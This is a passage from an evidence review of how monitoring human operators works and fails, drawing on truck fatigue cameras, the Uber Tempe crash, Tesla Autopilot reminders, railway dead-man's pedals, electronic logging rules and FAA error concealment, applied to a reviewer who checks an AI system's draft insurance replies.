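The comparison also favoured coaching because the lights reacted only to harsh manoeuvres, whereas a supervisor watching the video could also see a phone in the driver's hand or an unfastened seat belt. Bell and colleagues suggest that the lights might have done better if the outcome had counted only harsh manoeuvres. The data had problems too. One company did not assign its sites to groups at random, the observers worked for the camera vendor, and the researchers discarded 16% of the clips because something blocked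 the view or the camera was out of position.

An earlier American study by Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski found larger reductions. FleetOwner's *Rolling safely in cab video hitting the mark*, a trade press article, reports that the study covered 100 trucks over 17 weeks. The device recorded silently for the first four weeks, and drivers had both a warning light and coaching based on the videos for the remaining 13 weeks. Risky events fell by 52.2% in one fleet and 37% in the other. Hickman credited the combination of monitoring and coaching, but every driver received both, so the study can't separate their effects. It also had no control group. Bell and colleagues' control group improved without lights or coaching, so some of the reduction might have happened anyway.

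In another trucking fleet, drivers who received feedback improved significantly more than drivers who received none from supervisors, according to *Effects of Behavior-Based Driver Feedback Systems on Commercial Long Haul Operator Safety* (Pradhan, Lin and colleagues, 2017). The researchers did not assign drivers to the two groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the result is consistent with that of the trial with coaching.

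### What alarms, coaching and rest each contribute

The Australian and American results seem to conflict. An alarm alone coincided with a two-thirds fall in the Australian study, while a light alone had no detectable benefit in the American one. A vibrating seat may be much harder to ignore than a flashing light. The Australian study also had no control group, and might have found a smaller effect with one. Finally, the two studies measured different things, and drivers usually have more control over picking up a phone than over falling asleep.

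The best evidence that a simple warning can prevent crashes comes from rumble strips, the grooves in a road that shake a vehicle when it drifts out of its lane. The National Academies cite estimates that they reduce various kinds of crashes by 12% to more than 50%. On rural freeways in Maine, crashes in which a tired driver ran off the road fell by an estimated 58%. Rumble strips don't identify drivers or report them to an employer, so a warning can work without surveillance. This is a reason to ask whether employers who buy alarms also need data on their drivers.

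The effect of a warning may be brief, though. In a simulator experiment that the National Academies describe, 35 people drove right after a night shift. Hitting a rumble strip woke them up, but within about five minutes they were as sleepy as before. Some evidence from Connecticut also suggests that crashes increased on stretches without rumble strips when other parts of the same route had them. Tired drivers may have relied on the strips to wake them and kept driving until the strips ran out. A fatigue alarm could also encourage tired drivers to keep going.

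Coaching seems best suited to habits people can change at will, such as using a phone or not wearing a seat belt. It can't do much for a driver who has slept four hours. She needs to stop and rest, but may be able to only if her employer will let her arrive late. This could be why telling the employer made such a difference in Australia. The company could advise a driver to rest, send a replacement or change the roster. But the researchers had no record of what it did, and drivers may have just tried harder to avoid a call from the dispatcher, so we can't tell how much of the extra benefit came from rest and how much from pressure.

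Higginson, Dawson and Sprajcer interviewed nearly 80 people at 12 road freight and bus companies for *Fatigue/Distraction Detection Technology Use in the Australian Road Freight Transport Sector* (2019), a report for Australia's heavy vehicle regulator. The interviewees wanted drivers to have an incontestable legal right to stop when they felt too tired, and companies to have a matching power to order a driver off the road.

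The same distinction would apply at the insurer. A break will help a tired reviewer more if her supervisor can also reduce the number of drafts she has to finish that day. If she habitually approves drafts after reading two lines, talking with her about specific drafts is more promising. This is an inference from research on truck drivers, and none of these trials measured how well anyone spotted faults in a machine's output.

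### Do the cameras reduce crashes?

There is little evidence on crashes themselves. Bell and colleagues left collisions out of their analysis because the vendor, fearing liability, would not score them. NIOSH, the American workplace safety institute where Bell worked, lists as an open question whether drivers who brake hard more often are also more likely to crash. If they aren't, a fleet could get much better scores without becoming safer.

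Bell and colleagues describe a small pilot that did look at crashes. Across 37 commercial vehicles, the cost of crashes was 86% lower in the three years after the company introduced cameras and coaching than in the three years before. The pilot had no control group, and its report did not say whether the number of vehicles or the distance they drove had changed. With only 37 vehicles, one or two expensive crashes in the earlier period could also account for much of the difference.

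VTTI (2014), the transportation institute at Virginia Tech where Hickman worked, estimated the benefits of using one vendor's camera and coaching programme in every heavy truck and bus in the United States. It based the estimate on published figures for the programme's effectiveness, including those from Hickman and Hanowski's study. The estimate is weaker than it looks because that study counted risky events, and VTTI assumed a link between those events and crashes without testing it. According to Automotive Fleet, a trade publication, the vendor commissioned the work.

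Almost everyone Higginson and colleagues interviewed said that the technology greatly reduces fatigue and distraction. However, they worked for companies that had already chosen to buy or sell it, and an earlier review by the same regulator had found little solid evidence validating it in the field. The companies also reported about four distraction events for every fatigue event, so the Australian fleet study's impressive numbers are for fatigue, the rarer problem.

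A large drop in the number of drivers asleep at the wheel very likely prevents some crashes, but how many is unknown. Employers should treat the vendors' percentages as reductions in what the camera detects, not in crashes.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety operator in the driver's seat had the job of monitoring the road and the driving system, keeping her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, and taking over in an emergency. Unlike the truck drivers, she was overseeing an AI system, so the crash is direct evidence about oversight, although it is only one case and she was not a reviewer. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety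 Board's investigation report, describes the crash in detail.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had placed low in the centre console. A camera facing her recorded where she was looking. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes or so, and again about six seconds before the impact. She looked up with one second left and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

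The driving system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It identified the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, to avoid braking hard for false alarms, and it did not warn the operator during that second. The system therefore depended entirely on the operator's attention. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

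The camera did not prevent this, because Uber rarely looked at what it recorded. Managers told investigators that their spot checks were infrequent and usually followed a report that somebody had broken a rule. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks identified 18 operators who had used their phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed footage of the operator in the crash. That operator had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

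She presumably knew about the camera, since operators had to check before each trip that the dashboard cameras were working. Her distraction despite the camera is what we would expect if being recorded matters only when people think that someone will watch the footage. She risked dismissal but was unlikely to be caught. She had also completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode, which gave her good reason to think the car could manage without her. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, its term for poor monitoring of a machine that seldom fails.

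Uber had also removed an older safeguard, the second person in each test car. Until autumn 2017, one person was ready to take the wheel while the other made notes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to a single operator with a simpler tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB pointed out that the second person could have spotted a hazard and reminded the first what she was supposed to be doing.

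### What Uber changed, and what a live alarm could have done

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that monitors the operator's attention. If she looks away from the road for several seconds, a chime sounds and her supervisor gets a report, watches the video and decides whether to act. Uber told investigators that it used the system for coaching. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and required a break after two.

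By the NTSB's calculations, the operator would have stopped in time if she had braked as hard as possible at least two seconds before the impact. She looked down six seconds before the impact, so a chime set to sound after three seconds would have left her only one second to look up, see the woman and start braking. A chime set to four seconds would have come too late. A two-second chime would have given her a better chance, but it would also go off often during ordinary driving, when operators need to glance at mirrors or the tablet.

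The report to the supervisor might have mattered more. The operator looked away for 26.5 seconds about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. A supervisor who received a clip of this and opened it promptly could have called the operator and told her to pull over. Even if the supervisor had opened it the next morning, Uber would have learned of the problem in time to prevent later crashes. And if the operator had been through a few such conversations in previous months, she might have left the phone in her bag.

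Other changes could have prevented the crash even if the operator had been no more attentive. The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during self-driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements with the braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber found a way to keep Volvo's system on and stopped its own system from delaying the brakes.

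The NTSB said that the second operator and the live monitoring began to address Uber's poor oversight of its operators. It could not say how much the camera contributed, because Uber had changed the people, the software and the brakes at the same time, and by November 2019 was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 miles per hour. The NTSB also recommended that the federal road safety agency require companies to submit safety reports before testing, and check whether their plans included adequate monitoring of operators. The agency's policy at the time only encouraged companies to consider whether such monitoring was reasonable.

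The insurer has more time to intervene than Uber did, because a draft reply can wait, whereas a car keeps moving while its operator looks away. If the gaze data show that the reviewer approved a draft without looking at most of it, the software could return it to her before it goes to the customer, without having to notify her supervisor.

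## Can a monitor detect real attention, or do people learn to satisfy it?

Software that returned unread drafts to the reviewer would stop her most careless approvals. But she could still look at every line of a draft without checking it. In experiments, drivers have crashed into obstacles they were looking at. People who work under a monitor for weeks or months also tend to learn what it measures. Some then do the minimum needed to avoid triggering it, and some take less care with things it doesn't measure.

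### Drivers who crashed while looking at the obstacle

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes test-track experiments in which 76 people supervised a car that appeared to drive itself, though a safety driver in the back seat was secretly in control. After they had followed another car for half an hour at up to 70 km/h, that car changed lanes and revealed a rubbish bag or a dummy car about three seconds ahead. The automation did not react, so the participant had to brake or steer.

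The researchers had told participants beforehand that the automation had limits, including objects in the lane, and that they had to step in when necessary. During the drive, a researcher in the back seat watched each participant's eyes on video and triggered a warning message after long or repeated glances away from the road. Thirty participants also had to keep their hands on the wheel and got a reminder if they let go for more than five seconds.

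The reminders kept people's eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 (28%) still crashed while looking at the obstacle.

Victor and colleagues think these drivers saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) looked at the same 76 people in more detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* and report that 95% of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act, despite what the researchers had told them. About three-quarters realised too late, or not at all, that they needed to do anything. Everyone who crashed had reported high trust in the automation. Having to hold the wheel made no difference to how soon people responded, and some of those who didn't have to hold it crashed without ever touching it.

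Participants rated their trust after the incident, so some who had just crashed may have exaggerated that trust to excuse themselves. We also can't tell from the experiments whether the reminders prevented other crashes, because all 76 participants were subject to them. But the experiments establish that a person can show the usual outward signs of attention and still not understand that she has to act.

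The insurer's reviewer could make the same mistake. Suppose she reads all of a refusal but assumes that the AI system has already checked it against the policy. Her gaze record would be perfect, and she would approve the draft. She has much longer than three seconds to reconsider, but nothing prompts her to.

### What gaze can reveal

Gaze data can still be informative if the analysis goes beyond whether someone's eyes are on the road. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (Tivesten, Victor and colleagues, 2019) looked for early signs of who would crash among 54 drivers from the same set of experiments. It found three in the drive before the obstacle appeared: looking at the road ahead too little, being slow to look back after a reminder, and keeping the gaze unusually concentrated on the centre of the road. An algorithm that combined all three very accurately identified the drivers who crashed,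 although it may do worse with people whose data wasn't used to develop it.

The third pattern, staring straight ahead, was associated with crashing, yet a driver doing it would never set off an alarm for looking away. The insurer therefore could not assume that more looking is better. To use gaze this way, it would have to find out which patterns precede missed faults in its own reviewers' work.

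A study of online learning is closer to the reviewer's job, since it involved taking in material on a screen. In *Characterizing Learners’ Complex Attentional States During Online Multimedia Learning*, Chandran, Howatt and colleagues had 101 people work through a physics lesson in front of an eye tracker and a webcam, while another camera recorded what they saw. About every two minutes, participants answered an on-screen question about whether they had been zoning out. Afterwards, the researchers showed them footage of the times they had looked away for at least two seconds and asked what they had been doing.

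The learners spent 18.8% of the time looking away from the lesson while still working on it, for example by taking notes or thinking about what they had just heard. They spent only 2.2% looking away and thinking about something else. A camera that flagged every look away as a lapse would have been wrong about nine times out of ten.

The eye tracker would also have missed people who looked at the lesson while their minds were elsewhere. The researchers estimated that this happened 2% of the time, which is probably too low because they counted only the 15 seconds before each question that caught someone zoning out. Learners admitted to zoning out at 23% of the questions. If the questions came at typical moments, learners' minds were elsewhere for nearly a quarter of the time they spent looking at the lesson, and the eye tracker would have missed most of their inattention.

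These figures rely on people's own reports, and the learners knew the equipment was recording them, which may have kept them on task. Reviewers may also look away less often than students taking notes. But a reviewer who turns to a paper copy of the policy, or looks at the ceiling while she works out whether an exclusion applies, is probably doing her job well.

### Why half the alarms could be false

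Even a much better detector than this would produce many false alarms, because most people are attentive most of the time. Suppose the reviewer reads 5% of her 400 daily drafts inattentively, and the detector raises an alarm for 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It would catch 18 of the 20 drafts she read inattentively, but it would also raise an alarm for 19 of the other 380, so just over half of its 37 alarms would be false.

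The proportion depends heavily on how attentive she is to begin with:

| Drafts read inattentively | Correct alarms per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7 | 20 | 73% |
| 5% | 18 | 19 | 51% |
| 10% | 36 | 18 | 33% |
| 20% | 72 | 16 | 18% |

If the camera makes her more attentive, a larger share of its alarms will be false. She may then stop taking them seriously, as the National Academies warn that drivers do. If she is inattentive 5% of the time, nine in ten alarms will be correct only if the detector raises false alarms on no more than about 0.5% of the drafts she reads properly, a tenth of the rate assumed here.

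False alarms matter more if a supervisor counts them than if the reviewer only has to glance at a draft again. In the table, someone who is inattentive for 10% of her drafts gets 54 alarms a day, only twice as many as someone who is inattentive for 2%. Suppose the more attentive reviewer often looks away to think, so the detector wrongly flags 15% of the drafts she reads properly. She would get about 66 alarms a day, and a ranking based on alarms would place her below her less attentive colleague.

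A person could check each alarm before it counted against anyone, as analysts did for the Australian truck fleet. But those analysts were looking for closed eyes, which are easy to see on video. Nobody can tell from a three-second clip whether a woman looking at the ceiling is thinking about an insurance policy or her holiday.

### What Tesla drivers learned in a month

So far, none of this requires anyone to game the monitor by satisfying the measure without doing the work it is meant to show. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how people adapt to a monitor over time. They lent Tesla Model 3 cars for a month each to 14 people who had never used a system like Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. The participants drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, while cameras recorded their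 faces, hands and the road.

When Autopilot detected no hands on the wheel, it showed a small icon, a flashing blue light and a written instruction on the central screen. If the driver did not respond within about 15 seconds, the car sounded a tone, then two tones. Finally it sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The drivers triggered 3,858 of these reminder sequences, and 98% ended at the first, silent stage.

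| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts, all drivers together | 9 | 1 |
| Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

First-stage reminders rose by 26% and escalations fell by 64%. In the seconds around first-stage reminders, the share of time with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth, and the shares spent looking away from the road and doing things like eating or using a phone each rose by 9 points. Drivers put their hands back on the wheel no faster than before, but took them off again about a second sooner once the reminder stopped. They seem to have learned how long they could ignore the road before a reminder escalated. An employer who looked only at escalations would have concluded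 instead that the drivers had become much more attentive.

Autopilot used the force on the wheel to infer that the driver was holding it, so a nudge was enough to satisfy the system. In 126 cases the driver nudged the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. Turning a dial on the wheel also worked. But about half of the first-stage reminders went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel and weren't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. The reminders also drew drivers' eyes to the screen. The share of time they spent looking at the road fell from 77% just before a first-stage reminder to 56% during it.

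The cars had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not yet use it to monitor attention, so the results may not apply to newer systems that track the driver's eyes or head. A driver reading a phone could no longer satisfy such a system by resting a knee on the wheel. But she could still learn how long she can look away before the alarm sounds, and the Volvo experiments show that people can crash with their eyes on the road.

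It is unclear whether the drivers became less safe. Mueller and colleagues examined only the reminders and the ten seconds before and after each one, so we don't know whether total inattention rose. Long looks away from the road are especially dangerous, so replacing a few long lapses with many short ones could be an improvement. But IIHS, the American road safety institute that ran the study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that short lapses can become so frequent that the moments of attention between them are of little use. The sample was also small, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

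Some of the change may also have come from growing trust in the car, which would have happened even without reminders to game. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), a study from the same institutions of 29 people who each drove a Volvo for four weeks, found that drivers were more distracted when the car was steering than when they drove unaided. Ten drivers had the original software, and ten had an update that kept the automated steering on more continuously. The other nine had the update plus stronger reminders, with colours and sounds that became more urgent. Those nine spent 22.6% of their motorway driving doing things like eating or handling a phone, compared with 13.4% and 11.8% in the other two groups. The stronger reminders clearly didn't solve the problem, but this doesn't show that they backfired, because the researchers had recruited people who drove more on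 motorways for that group and had trained them differently.

The fall in lockouts is more encouraging. Losing Autopilot for the rest of a trip was a real penalty, and drivers learned to avoid it. Monitoring with consequences can evidently change behaviour within weeks. But people change whatever the consequences depend on, which here was the force they applied to the steering wheel.

### Pedals that stayed down

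Railways had faced this problem decades earlier. In February 1986, a Canadian National (CN) freight train ran past two signals near Hinton, Alberta, and hit a passenger train, killing 23 people. *Report of the Commission of Inquiry into the Hinton Train Collision* (Foisy, 1986) examines how a crew could have let this happen. The lead locomotive had a dead-man's pedal, which the driver had to keep pressed to the floor. If the pedal came up, a whistle sounded, and six seconds later the train braked.

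Many crew members told Foisy that drivers habitually held the pedal down with something other than a foot, sometimes for an entire trip. They did this partly because keeping a foot on it for hours was uncomfortable. CN's managers had known about the practice for years and had tried both a lighter pedal and stricter supervision. Drivers used the pedal properly when a supervisor rode in the cab, so the supervisor learned very little about what they did on other days. Foisy could not establish whether the driver of the freight train had wedged the pedal that morning, but considered it possible.

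CN had been installing a better device since 1978, but only 459 of its roughly 1,800 locomotives had it by 1985. The device reset a timer whenever the driver used one of six ordinary controls or pressed a button. If the driver did neither for between 20 and 127 seconds, depending on the train's speed, a light flashed and a whistle grew louder. The train braked if there was still no response after about 23 seconds. The freight train's second locomotive had this device, but the lead locomotive did not. Foisy thought the newer device was more reliable and harder to tamper with, despite some evidence that drivers could bypass it too.

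A driver who was busy driving satisfied this device without doing anything extra. The insurer could do the same by asking the reviewer to click on the policy clause that supports each refusal, which would be part of checking the draft, unlike pressing a button to prove that she is awake. The button is also the weaker part of the railway device, because a driver who has pressed it thousands of times could probably do so without looking at the signals.

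A monitor can also fail when nobody has tried to defeat it. On 31 January 2003 a passenger train overturned at about 117 km/h on a curve near Waterfall, south of Sydney, killing the driver and six passengers. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* found that the driver had very probably become incapacitated shortly after leaving a station, with the train at full power. The train had a pedal that was meant to stop it if the driver was no longer alert. But according to a summary of the later inquiry on Research Data Australia, a research catalogue, the weight of the collapsed driver's legs was enough to hold the pedal in position.

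The inquiry found that the railway's managers had been warned about the pedal as early as 1988, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2004), a left-wing news site. At least three reports between 1992 and 1996 called the pedal inadequate, noted that the weight of an unconscious man's leg could override it, and recommended adding a button that drivers would have to press periodically. The train's guard was also supposed to intervene if the driver was incapacitated, but did not. Anyone who buys a monitor should test it on the failure it is meant to catch. For the insurer, that means asking some reviewers to look at drafts without reading them and checking whether the camera detects the difference.

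Foisy also compared how two railways supervised their crews. CN avoided secret checks because it thought they caused resentment, and it let drivers know when it was measuring their speed by radar. Its rival Canadian Pacific sometimes turned a signal red without warning, watched whether the crew responded, and told them the result afterwards. A crew could pass that test only by noticing the signal. Foisy concluded that Canadian Pacific's approach was much more likely to make crews respect the rules, and recommended it to CN. This conclusion was based on testimony about the two companies' procedures, not on a comparison of their accident records.

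### When truck drivers could no longer fudge their hours

People can also comply fully with a monitor and make up for it in other ways. The United States limits how many hours truck drivers can work before they rest. Many drivers used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which were easier to falsify. From 18 December 2017, the federal government required nearly all large trucks to carry a device that logs the hours electronically. The device monitors activity rather than attention, but its purpose was to keep tired drivers off the road. The Department of Transportation expected the requirement to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

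Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, tested this with data from four million roadside inspections and all federally recorded crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. They compared smaller companies, which were the most likely to have waited for the deadline, with a handful of large ones that had installed the devices years before. According to a summary from the University of Arkansas, where Balthrop worked, after the change companies with a single truck had 43% fewer violations of the rules on driving hours but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely.

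The researchers call this "offense displacement", a term from criminology. Drivers often earn more by covering more miles, and they could no longer do that by working past the legal limit. In *ELD Mandate* (Lockridge, 2022), a trade press article, Balthrop explains that a driver whose dashboard shows 20 minutes left has a reason to rush. The article reports 11.6% more accidents among independent owner-operators and 9% more among companies with 2 to 20 trucks. The university's more cautious summary concludes that crashes among small companies did not fall and may have risen.

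The improvement in hours may also be smaller than it looks. Lockridge notes that most of the earlier violations were for errors in drivers' logs, which electronic logging almost eliminated. Fewer violations therefore don't necessarily mean that drivers slept more.

Steve Bryan, the head of a data firm called Vigillo, disputed the rise in unsafe driving. He told CCJ, a trucking magazine, that speeding violations across the industry were dramatically lower in the eight months after strict enforcement began on 1 April 2018 than in the eight months before. He suggested that speeding had fallen because many companies bought the logging devices as part of larger systems that also report a truck's speed to the office. Bryan was apparently responding to an early version of the research, *Did the Electronic Logging Device Mandate Reduce Accidents?* (2019), and did not dispute its findings on crashes.

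Both findings could be right, because an industry-wide total can fall while violations rise among the smallest companies. A woman who owns and drives her only truck, for example, has nobody in an office checking her speed. But this doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because Lockridge reports that Scott and colleagues found more unsafe driving at companies of every size. Bryan had no control group, and his "before" period included more than three months when the devices were already compulsory. The result for small companies is therefore better supported, even though its control group had only seven or eight companies. If Bryan's explanation is correct, it suggests that employers can limit displacement by also measuring the other behaviour, at least when it's as easy to measure as speed.

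### What a gaze rule would displace

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained this kind of displacement in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), long before the trucking rule. Economic theory implied that employers should often tie pay to results, yet many pay a fixed wage. Their model shows that a fixed wage can be the best policy even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives, because most jobs consist of several tasks and rewarding one draws effort away from the others.

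The insurer's reviewer has at least two tasks, reading the draft and comparing it with source documents such as the policy. Suppose she has 60 seconds per draft after breaks and, when unwatched, spends 30 seconds on each task. The insurer then requires her to look at the draft for at least 45 seconds, because the camera can measure that easily. This leaves her 15 seconds for the documents. She has obeyed the rule honestly, and her gaze record shows 50% more attention to the draft.

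Whether she catches more faults depends on where the faults are. Say that 1,000 drafts contain 20 faults. Ten are visible in the draft itself, such as a sum that doesn't add up, and the other ten come to light only when she checks the policy. The detection rates here are invented:

| | Visible in the draft, of 10 | Visible only from the policy, of 10 | Total caught, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwatched: 30 seconds on each | 7 | 5 | 12 |
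| Gaze rule: 45 seconds on the draft, 15 on the policy | 8 | 2 | 10 |

She catches one more fault by spending an extra 15 seconds on the draft, but misses three that she would have caught by spending that time on the policy. If all 20 faults had been visible in the draft, the same rule would have raised the number she caught from 14 to 16.

Holmström and Milgrom's model makes this trade-off precise. When the employer can measure only one of two tasks, the best reward for each extra unit of it is

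reward = (B₁ − k × B₂) ÷ (1 + R)

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured one. The term k is the unmeasured effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. R allows for risk, and is larger when the measure is noisy or the worker strongly dislikes uncertain pay. The reviewer's time is fixed, so every second she adds to the draft comes off the policy, and k is 1. If a second on the policy is worth more than a second on the draft, the best reward for looking at the draft is below zero, so the insurer should not encourage it at all, however accurate its camera is. The gaze rule sets a minimum instead of paying by the second, but it also pushes her time toward the draft.

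The argument assumes that a reviewer on a fixed wage would do a reasonable amount of both tasks. If she has become so used to good drafts that she approves most of them unread, she isn't spending 30 seconds on the policy either, so the rule takes little time away from it and might help by making her at least look at the draft. A gaze rule is therefore most likely to do harm when it applies to conscientious reviewers, who were already dividing their time sensibly.

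The insurer could instead require the reviewer to look at each document for 30 seconds. That would remove the reason to neglect the policy, but she could still look at it without comparing it to anything. The rule would also force her to spend as long on a simple acknowledgement as on a disputed claim, even though she knows which drafts need more of her time.

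## Does monitoring make operators hide errors and protect themselves?

A gaze rule would change how the insurer's reviewer divides her time, and a record of her mistakes might also change what she tells her employer. Suppose she realises that she approved an unjustified refusal earlier that day. The insurer can correct the letter if she reports the mistake, but the report may count against her, and the customer may never complain if she says nothing.

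US air traffic control provides unusually good evidence on how people respond to monitoring, because for decades some facilities detected controllers' errors automatically while others relied on people to report them. Investigators found clear cases of people concealing errors, and managers played the largest part. There is much weaker evidence that controllers changed how they handled aircraft to protect themselves.

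### How the authorities learn of a controller's error

Air traffic controllers have to keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. Around 2000, this was usually 5 miles for aircraft en route and 3 miles near airports, unless one aircraft was at least 1,000 feet above the other (2,000 feet at the highest altitudes). An operational error occurs when a controller, or another part of the system, lets aircraft get closer than the minimum.

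Some operational errors are far more dangerous than others. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Actions to Reduce Operational Errors and Deviations Have Not Been Effective* (2000), an audit by the US transport department's internal watchdog, gives two examples. An aircraft following another at 4.9 miles breaks the 5-mile rule but creates no collision hazard. Two jets 5 miles apart, flying straight at each other at 600 miles per hour each, will collide in 15 seconds.

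*A Human Factors Review of the Operational Error Literature* (Schroeder, Bailey and colleagues, 2006) describes error-detection software introduced in the mid-1980s at the US Federal Aviation Administration's en-route centres, which handle aircraft at high altitude. When two aircraft came too close, the software alerted a manager, who then determined who was responsible. It became known as the "snitch patch". The centres already had a separate program that helped controllers avoid errors by warning them when aircraft were about to get too close.

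Terminal facilities had no equivalent of the snitch patch, so they learned of an error only if the controller admitted it or a colleague, supervisor or pilot reported it.

Controllers had reasons to stay silent about errors. After an error, the FAA took them off duty for retraining that lasted between two days and three weeks. Their union considered this serious discipline, but FAA managers disagreed and told the auditors that they imposed penalties such as loss of pay only in extreme cases. The FAA's *Air Traffic Quality Assurance* (2002), a set of rules for investigating errors, softened the consequences of minor ones. Controllers could return to work as soon as the preliminary investigation ended, and managers could not withdraw their certification or order remedial training. After a more serious error, managers could still do either if the controller's record warranted it.

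### How many errors went unreported?

The number of reported errors rose from 353 in 1982 to 1,888 in 1984, the year automatic detection reached all the domestic centres, according to the FAA's *Profile of Operational Errors in the National Airspace System* (1988). Automatic detection probably accounts for much of this rise, but we can't tell how much, because neither staffing nor traffic was normal in 1982. The system had lost 11,500 controllers after a strike in August 1981.

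Comparing the two kinds of facility is more informative. In fiscal 2003 the 20 centres with automatic detection reported 684 errors, while 504 terminal facilities reported 501. The centres handled only about a quarter of air traffic operations, so they reported roughly four times as many errors per operation. Terminal work is different, and its true error rate may be lower. But pilots, neighbouring facilities and other outsiders first identified 22% of the terminal errors, compared with 4% of those at the centres. This suggests that terminal staff were failing to report many errors they knew about or could have found.

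### Seven years of taking controllers' word for it

The terminal radar facility at Dallas-Fort Worth recorded both radar and radio traffic, so it could easily check whether aircraft had come too close together. But for about seven years, its supervisors replayed the recordings only if a controller first admitted that aircraft had, or might have, come too close. If the controller said that the aircraft had stayed far enough apart, the supervisor closed the case. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2005) traces this practice to a former manager, who put it in writing in 2000.

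Anne Whiteman, a supervisor, exposed the practice. She first complained in 2002 about three unreported errors. An FAA investigator confirmed two of them but treated each as a separate incident and missed the pattern. She complained again in 2004, this time to an agency that protects government whistleblowers, and said her superiors had retaliated against her and her colleagues had harassed her.

The facility reported 2 errors between 1 January and 24 June 2004. The next day a newer manager ordered supervisors to replay the recordings whenever they suspected an error, and by the end of December the facility had confirmed 36. The inspectors also replayed 15 suspected errors from May and June that supervisors had dismissed, and found that 5 were real.

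It isn't clear why the former manager had restricted the recordings. One supervisor recalled him saying that his performance ratings depended on the number of errors and staff grievances, and that checking the recordings would "infuriate the union". The manager gave the inspectors conflicting accounts, but admitted that he had once destroyed a report on a confirmed error. The inspectors concluded that a bonus scheme, which gave controllers four hours off after 90 days without an error, was not a significant factor. The scheme began in 2002, years after the restriction.

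### How managers reclassified 62 events

The FAA promised two years of unannounced inspections at Dallas-Fort Worth, but the last one took place in June 2005. After that, officials in Washington and Boston looked at samples of radar data and asked the facility to assess itself, and its managers reported "100% compliance".

Managers at DFW TRACON were now investigating suspected errors and then misclassifying them. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2008) identifies 62 misclassified events between November 2005 and July 2007. Managers had attributed 39 to pilots and recorded the other 23 as "non-events". Fifty-two were actually operational errors, including 15 in the two most serious categories. In the other ten, a controller had let an aircraft enter a colleague's airspace without proper coordination.

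The managers had radar recordings of these events but used them selectively. The facility had three radar sensors, whose measurements of the same event could differ by up to 300 feet. Managers sometimes used a sensor that showed enough separation instead of the one that had fed the controller's screen. In other cases they closed an investigation on the grounds that the controllers and pilots had coordinated properly, although the recordings showed that they had done so only after the aircraft were too close.

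Honest mistakes can't easily explain how often Dallas-Fort Worth blamed pilots for controllers' errors. From March to July 2007, a quarter of the incidents it attributed to pilots (8 of 32) were really controllers' errors, compared with about 3% (14 of 533) at other terminal radar facilities. The inspectors concluded that managers had misclassified events intentionally, but they could not establish a motive. Two managers said they saw it as their job to find a way, within the rules, to avoid blaming the controller. The inspectors found no evidence that pay was the reason. Raises depended on the FAA meeting at least 27 of 30 national targets, and a single facility could hardly affect any one of them.

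The way the facility checked its own work made this easier. The head of quality assurance reported to the facility's top managers, who evaluated that person's performance and had an interest in a low error count. In August 2007 the FAA named Dallas-Fort Worth the region's large terminal radar facility of the year, an award based partly on the number of errors.

In this second period, cases typically began when a controller reported a possible error, so much of the concealment happened after an honest report. At least three pilots received letters of warning or correction because managers had wrongly blamed them for errors.

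Neither case shows that closer monitoring leads to more concealment, since both happened at a facility without automatic detection. But they show that recordings are of little use if the people who interpret them want a low error count. At the insurer, a team leader who answers for her team's missed faults might attribute a customer's complaint to an unclear policy rather than a reviewer's mistake. If the insurer wants accurate counts, someone outside the team should make that decision.

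### Did controllers widen the gaps between aircraft?

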